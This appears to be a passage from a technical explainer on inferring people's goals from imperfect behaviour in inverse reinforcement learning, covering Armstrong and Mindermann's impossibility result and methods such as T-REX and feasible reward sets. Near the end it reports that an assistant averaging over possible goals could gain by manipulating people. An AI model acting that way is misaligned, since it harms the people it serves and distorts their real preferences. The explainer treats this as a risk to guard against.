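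The demonstrations can't show whether the person neglected the laptop or didn't care about it, but they can show which features to check, because a feature that someone controls carefully varies little between demonstrations and a neglected one varies a lot. Merker and colleagues' robot compares each feature's variance with simulated examples of both cases, tells the person which feature is in doubt and asks for more demonstrations. It then assigns that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

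In simulation, this generally recovered the person's preferences with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after an explanation raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018. Letting people watch the robot first didn't help. Both effects are small, and the explanations in the study always named the right feature, whereas a working system would sometimes name the wrong one.

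### How a wrong β shows in practice

A wrong β is easy to miss because the observer can still predict the same person's choices accurately. The observer who assumed β = 5 for the unskilled person inferred a gap of 0.05, and together these values correctly predict that the person will pick A 56% of the time. Accuracy on held-out choices is therefore no evidence that β is right. The error can be detected only when information other than these choices establishes the size of the gap.

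An analyst can test the assumed β by adding a known payment to one option. Suppose values are in pounds and the analyst adds 20p to option B. The unskilled person's true gap falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and they still pick A 54% of the time. The observer expects the gap to fall to −0.15 and predicts 32%. About 40 choices would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates. If people respond to known payments less than the model predicts, the assumed β is too high, and if they respond more, it is too low.

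When a group's assumed rationality is wrong, the usual sign is that inferred preferences get stronger with skill. If beginners on a chess site seem nearly indifferent to winning while masters seem to care a great deal, the analyst has probably given everyone the same β. The beginners might really care less, so the analyst needs to check against evidence other than their moves, such as how they respond to a prize.

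When there are few demonstrations and the assumed rationality β is too high, the inference produces confident conclusions that depend on single actions. To check for this, the analyst can remove one trajectory at a time and repeat the inference. If a reward function goes from almost certain to almost impossible, the inference is counting slips as deliberate choices. When β is too low, the conclusions stay close to the prior even after many consistent choices.

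A false belief can cause failures that look like a wrong β. If the rewards are known and the best-fitting β is zero or negative, the person is choosing the worse option at least as often as the better one, and a false belief is a more likely cause than noise. Raising the stakes helps to distinguish the two. Under the Boltzmann formula, people make fewer errors as the difference in reward between the options grows, whereas the traveller with the old timetable will miss the faster train however urgent the journey. If the traveller took the faster train after seeing the new timetable, the false belief was probably the cause.

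Near-duplicate options cause another such failure. Suppose someone is indifferent between two kinds of answer, but the list contains ten paraphrases of the first and one example of the second. If the person picks each kind half the time, each paraphrase gets 5% of the choices and the other answer gets 50%. At β = 1, the observer infers a preference of ln(10), or 2.3, for the other answer, where none exists. Pitis suggests checking whether the ratio between the probabilities of two options changes when other options are added or removed. If it does, the Boltzmann formula is wrong for that set of options, and no β will fix it, but grouping similar options and modelling the choice of group separately can.

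Before acting on an inferred goal, the analyst should repeat the inference with β halved and doubled, and with separate values of β for people or features where skill may differ. If the recommended action stays the same, the uncertainty about β does not matter for that decision. If it changes and there are only a few demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues' results favour the lower value.

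## Inferring goals when the level of rationality is unknown

Repeating an inference with β halved and doubled shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed amount of noise. But every positive β assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Without that assumption, an observer cannot learn both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour alone, however much behaviour they observe.

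Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this with a simple model. They use the term *planner* for the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, so the planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if

p(R) = π

The observer sees the agent's policy π and wants to infer its reward function R. But every R is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever R is.

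### Four explanations of one move

Take the chess position in which White threatens mate on f7, and suppose Black considers only two moves. Pawn to g6 stops the mate and knight to f6 allows it. A player who always chooses the knight could have any of these combinations of goal and planner:

| Explanation | Reward for the knight move | Reward for the pawn move | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Picks the move with the highest reward |
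| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Picks the move with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Always plays the knight |
| Beginner | −1 | 1 | Attacks the queen and overlooks the mate |

Most people would choose the beginner explanation, unless they knew that the opponent was the player's child. But all four predict the same move.

The problem remains if the player chooses the knight only 80% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational player with β = 1 does this if the knight move is better by 1.39, and so does a player with β = −1 if it is worse by 1.39. A player with no preferences could also do this out of habit.

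Watching the player in other positions doesn't help distinguish these explanations. The rational explanation can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the player does in each position, and the anti-rational and no-preference explanations can be extended in the same way. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information. Varying the environment can reduce the ambiguity that remains when people are known to choose rationally, but not the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational they are.

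An assistant that acts on a wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for every policy the assistant might follow, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Without an assumption about the planner, the assistant can't use the person's behaviour to rule out that reward function.

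### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
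2. That program needs only a few more lines to become the no-preference explanation, the rational explanation that rewards whatever the person does, or its anti-rational opposite. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length.
3. Reversing the signs in the explanation we would accept takes only a few more symbols. The result has a player who wants to lose and a planner that works against this wish in exactly the right way.
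4. The explanation we would accept is probably longer than the three in step 2, because it has to specify how much people err and where. For example, people offer more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and this *anchoring bias* seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Step 4 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If brains work out behaviour from goals, the shortest program for human behaviour might do so too. The explanation we would accept would then be about as short as the others, so simplicity would still give little reason to prefer it.

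Even a small difference in length could matter, since an explanation ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its prior probability. But which of two opposite explanations is longer may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the highest value or the lowest, which is an arbitrary basis for deciding what someone wants. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve this problem.

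Some critics reply that the argument would also rule out relying on simplicity in physics, where it works well, because a physicist could reverse a sign in a theory and cancel it elsewhere. However, an engineer would make the same decisions using either version of the theory, while an assistant that reverses a person's goals gives the opposite advice.

### What people assume about one another

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time. The essay *Normative assumptions regret* points out that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a value, and that such judgements often help to predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about reasonable goals and planning that observation alone can't provide. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple normative assumption can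 single out a complicated reward function.

Analysts can test some of these assumptions:

- People plan in the same way in similar tasks. An analyst can learn a person's biases from some tasks with known rewards and check the predictions on others.
- A learner's later attempts are better than earlier ones. Someone who knows the goal can compare a sample of attempts.
- People's choices follow a single reward function. Preferences that go round in a circle, or change with the wording of a question, count against this.

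The last of these is in dispute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people have values they can't measure on a common scale, and that they construct some preferences only when they have to choose.

No test of behaviour can establish that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational. Suppose an analyst adds a payment to one option and people choose it more often. They may like money and choose rationally, or dislike money and choose anti-rationally. Asking them doesn't settle which is true, because an answer is also behaviour. It is evidence of a preference only if people answer honestly, and *Normative assumptions* notes that they sometimes lie or mislead.

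Looking inside an agent could help an observer infer its goals, if the observer already knows how to interpret what is there. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Her reasoning would show which explanation is right only to someone who already knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob.

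### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random error can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later, but an observer who had seen the student misjudge other deadlines could tell.

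Shah and colleagues tested this idea with simulated demonstrators on small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of demonstrator was rational and five were biased: one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two drawn to immediate rewards in different ways. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The observer received 8,000 policies and used a neural network as the planner.

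In one method, the network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the observer then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another, with no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate simulated rational agents, then adjusted its planner and the inferred rewards together. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, calculated from the paper's results for each kind of demonstrator.

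| Planner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned from a rational starting point | 87% | 86% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect rationality | 96% | 48% |
| Learned with neither known rewards nor a rational start | 3% | 3% |

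The planner in the bottom row illustrates the impossibility result. It recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the rational demonstrator's actions, while the two successful learning methods predicted 62% and 64%. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a method has separated goals from biases correctly.

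Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. This fits the results without noise, where learning biases did no better than assuming rationality, probably because most biased demonstrators still reached the best square. But the exact calculation did very badly with noise, which doesn't fit their conclusion. A fairer comparison would include an exact calculation that allows for noise.

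*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to infer a reward function directly from new behaviour, without modelling the planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this did at least as well for all 12 kinds of demonstrator as the planner learned from known rewards.

They also used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with rewards. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Ordinary imitation made no progress. The method also worked when demonstrators reached for the mirror image of the goal, much like anti-rational agents, because its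 training examples contained the same reversal.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. In a harder version of the pick-up task, where demonstrators circled the wrong place, the robot closed 78% of the distance after full training. It closed 50% with 80 training tasks, and 2% with 80 tasks and only 100 labelled situations in each. If the robot later went somewhere the labels didn't cover, the inferred reward could be falsely high there, and the robot learned to pursue that reward.

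Both approaches require knowing what the demonstrators wanted in the training tasks. Researchers can pay people to reach a certain target, but people may make different mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Either approach would then misinterpret those mistakes, with no sign of the error.

### Inferring how long an agent searches

Some errors happen because people stop thinking too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model an agent as searching for good actions for a limited number of steps, its *inference budget*. They estimate the budget b and the reward function R together:

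P(a | s) = Σ over b of P(b | agent) × P(a | s, R, b)

In one example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find, though no further away, the agent goes to the blue one. A limited search can explain this change, but the Boltzmann formula can't, because the values of the two routes stay the same.

Jacob and colleagues simulated maze agents with search budgets of 1 to 20 steps. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the agents followed exactly the search procedure that the method assumed. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since guessing among four directions would have scored 25%.

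In human chess games, the estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which is good evidence that the budget reflects something real about how people play. The method predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, only slightly better than 43.6% with the same budget for everyone and 42.1% with no search. It also assumed that players want to win, so the experiment inferred their skill but not their goals.

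Varying the difficulty of a decision could still help to distinguish a weak chess player from one who is losing on purpose. A beginner who wants to win should stop a checkmate when the threat is easy to see, while a parent who wants their child to win should keep allowing it.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

Someone who can't perform a task well may still know which of two attempts was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. It looks for a reward function that makes the rankings likely:

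P(j ranks above i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

Here R(i) is the total reward that the reward function assigns to trajectory i. If one trajectory ranks above another, they can't both have zero reward, so the rankings rule out the no-preference explanation. They also rule out the opposite goal, assuming the ranker isn't anti-rational, because reversing the signs of a reward function that fits the rankings would reverse the order it predicts.

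Brown and colleagues recorded a program while it was still learning to play eight Atari games, and gave T-REX 12 ranked demonstrations from each game. They then trained a new player on the rewards T-REX inferred, and this player beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games.

| Game | Best demonstration | Player trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
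| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The scores somewhat overstate T-REX's typical performance, since each is the best of three training runs. A higher score also doesn't prove that T-REX inferred the right goal. In Pong, the inferred reward function gave more reward to long games without a clear winner, which score higher than heavy losses.

These rankings came from the true scores. When online workers ranked the same demonstrations from videos, their majority judgements were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With the workers' rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, T-REX's score fell to almost zero.

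Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learner's attempts by when they were made, so nobody had to judge them. For two of three simulated walking robots, this generally worked about as well as ranking by true performance. With either ranking, the third robot did much worse than its best demonstration when that demonstration was fairly good.

### Keeping every goal that fits

Rankings are no use when demonstrators are equally good overall but at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They keep every reward function R for which each demonstrator k satisfies

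best possible reward under R − reward earned by k under R ≤ εₖ

where εₖ is that demonstrator's limit. The result is a *feasible reward set*. Each additional demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben share the same goal and choose between trains A and B. Each train's reward is at least zero, and the two rewards add up to 1. Ana has an old timetable and takes B 80% of the time. Ben checks live departures and takes A 90% of the time. From journeys where the goal was known, the observer has learned that Ana's average reward per journey is at most 0.4 below the better train's, and Ben's is at most 0.09 below.

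If A is better by d, Ana loses 0.8 × d, so d can be at most 0.5. If B is better, she loses at most 0.2, which is within her limit, so her journeys are consistent with even the strongest preference for B. If B is better by d, Ben loses 0.9 × d, so d can be at most 0.1.

| Evidence | Possible advantage of A over B | Largest loss from recommending A | Largest loss from recommending B |
|---|---|---|---|
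| Ana's journeys | −1 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ana's and Ben's journeys | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both, and an honest ranking of A above B | Above 0, up to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With only Ana's journeys, an assistant designed to limit its largest possible loss would recommend train B. Adding Ben's journeys changes the recommendation to train A but doesn't prove that A is better. The ranking settles which train is better, but not by how much.

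If the limits are wrong, they can exclude the true reward function without the observer noticing. If A is really better by 0.28 but the observer sets Ana's limit at 0.05, A's advantage can be at most about 0.06. No contradiction appears, because a reward function that values everything equally satisfies every limit. If the observer had evidence that A is better by at least 0.1, adding that requirement would leave no possible reward function and so expose the mistake.

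Kim and colleagues tested the method on grids with 20 hidden shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew only one. From the set, they chose the reward function that most favoured the demonstrators over a poor policy. They then measured the gap between the best behaviour under the true reward function and optimal behaviour under the chosen one, scoring both with the chosen function. The gap shrank from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with 20. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, it only shrank from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method rewarded the detours that most demonstrators took.

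Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic done with five software tools, using demonstrations from demonstrators who each understood one. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32% across all numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This requires some other way to recognise good performance.

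### Choosing a method and deciding how much to report

The methods need different information about skill. ILEED, an imitation learning method, estimates each demonstrator's expertise from the same behaviour it learns to imitate. This doesn't avoid the problem, because ILEED assumes errors are random.

| Method | What it needs to know about skill | What else it needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
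| Learning biases from known rewards | That biases are the same in new tasks | Many similar tasks with known rewards | Wrong goals on held-out tasks with known rewards |
| Learning biases from a rational start | That demonstrators are close to rational | Many similar tasks | Different starting points fit equally well but give different goals |
| Supervised reward inference | That new behaviour resembles the training behaviour | Reward labels wherever the finished system may go | High inferred rewards in places without labels |
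| Inference budgets | That errors come from stopping a certain kind of search early | Decisions of varying difficulty | Budgets that don't rise with ratings or thinking time |
| Ranked demonstrations | Which attempts are better | A ranker who knows the goal and is honest | Wrong order for held-out pairs |
| Feasible reward sets | A limit on each demonstrator's shortfall | Demonstrators with the same goal | A set that stays wide, or excludes a goal known to be right |

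Starting with rankings usually takes the least effort. Comparing every pair of 12 demonstrations takes only 66 judgements, and the ranker doesn't need to be able to do the task. If some rewards are known, the analyst should hold some of them back to test the chosen method, because correct predictions of behaviour don't show that the inferred rewards are right.

The analyst can report a single goal if the same action is best under every goal that fits the evidence. Otherwise the analyst should report all the goals that fit and the largest possible loss from each action, as in the train example. If one action's largest possible loss is small, it is reasonable to take that action without settling on a goal. If every action could lead to a large loss, the analyst should collect a ranking or find a more skilled demonstrator before acting.

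The analyst should also report a set of possible goals when only an untestable assumption separates two goals, and should state that assumption. If the demonstrators may have different goals, each needs a separate set, because a combined set could exclude what one of them wants.

A system can infer the wrong goals from behaviour it has influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the product. They also show that an assistant that averages over possible goals may gain by manipulating someone if it gives even a small probability to a goal that would be very easy to satisfy once the person has been manipulated. The analyst should therefore infer goals from behaviour recorded before the system could affect it.
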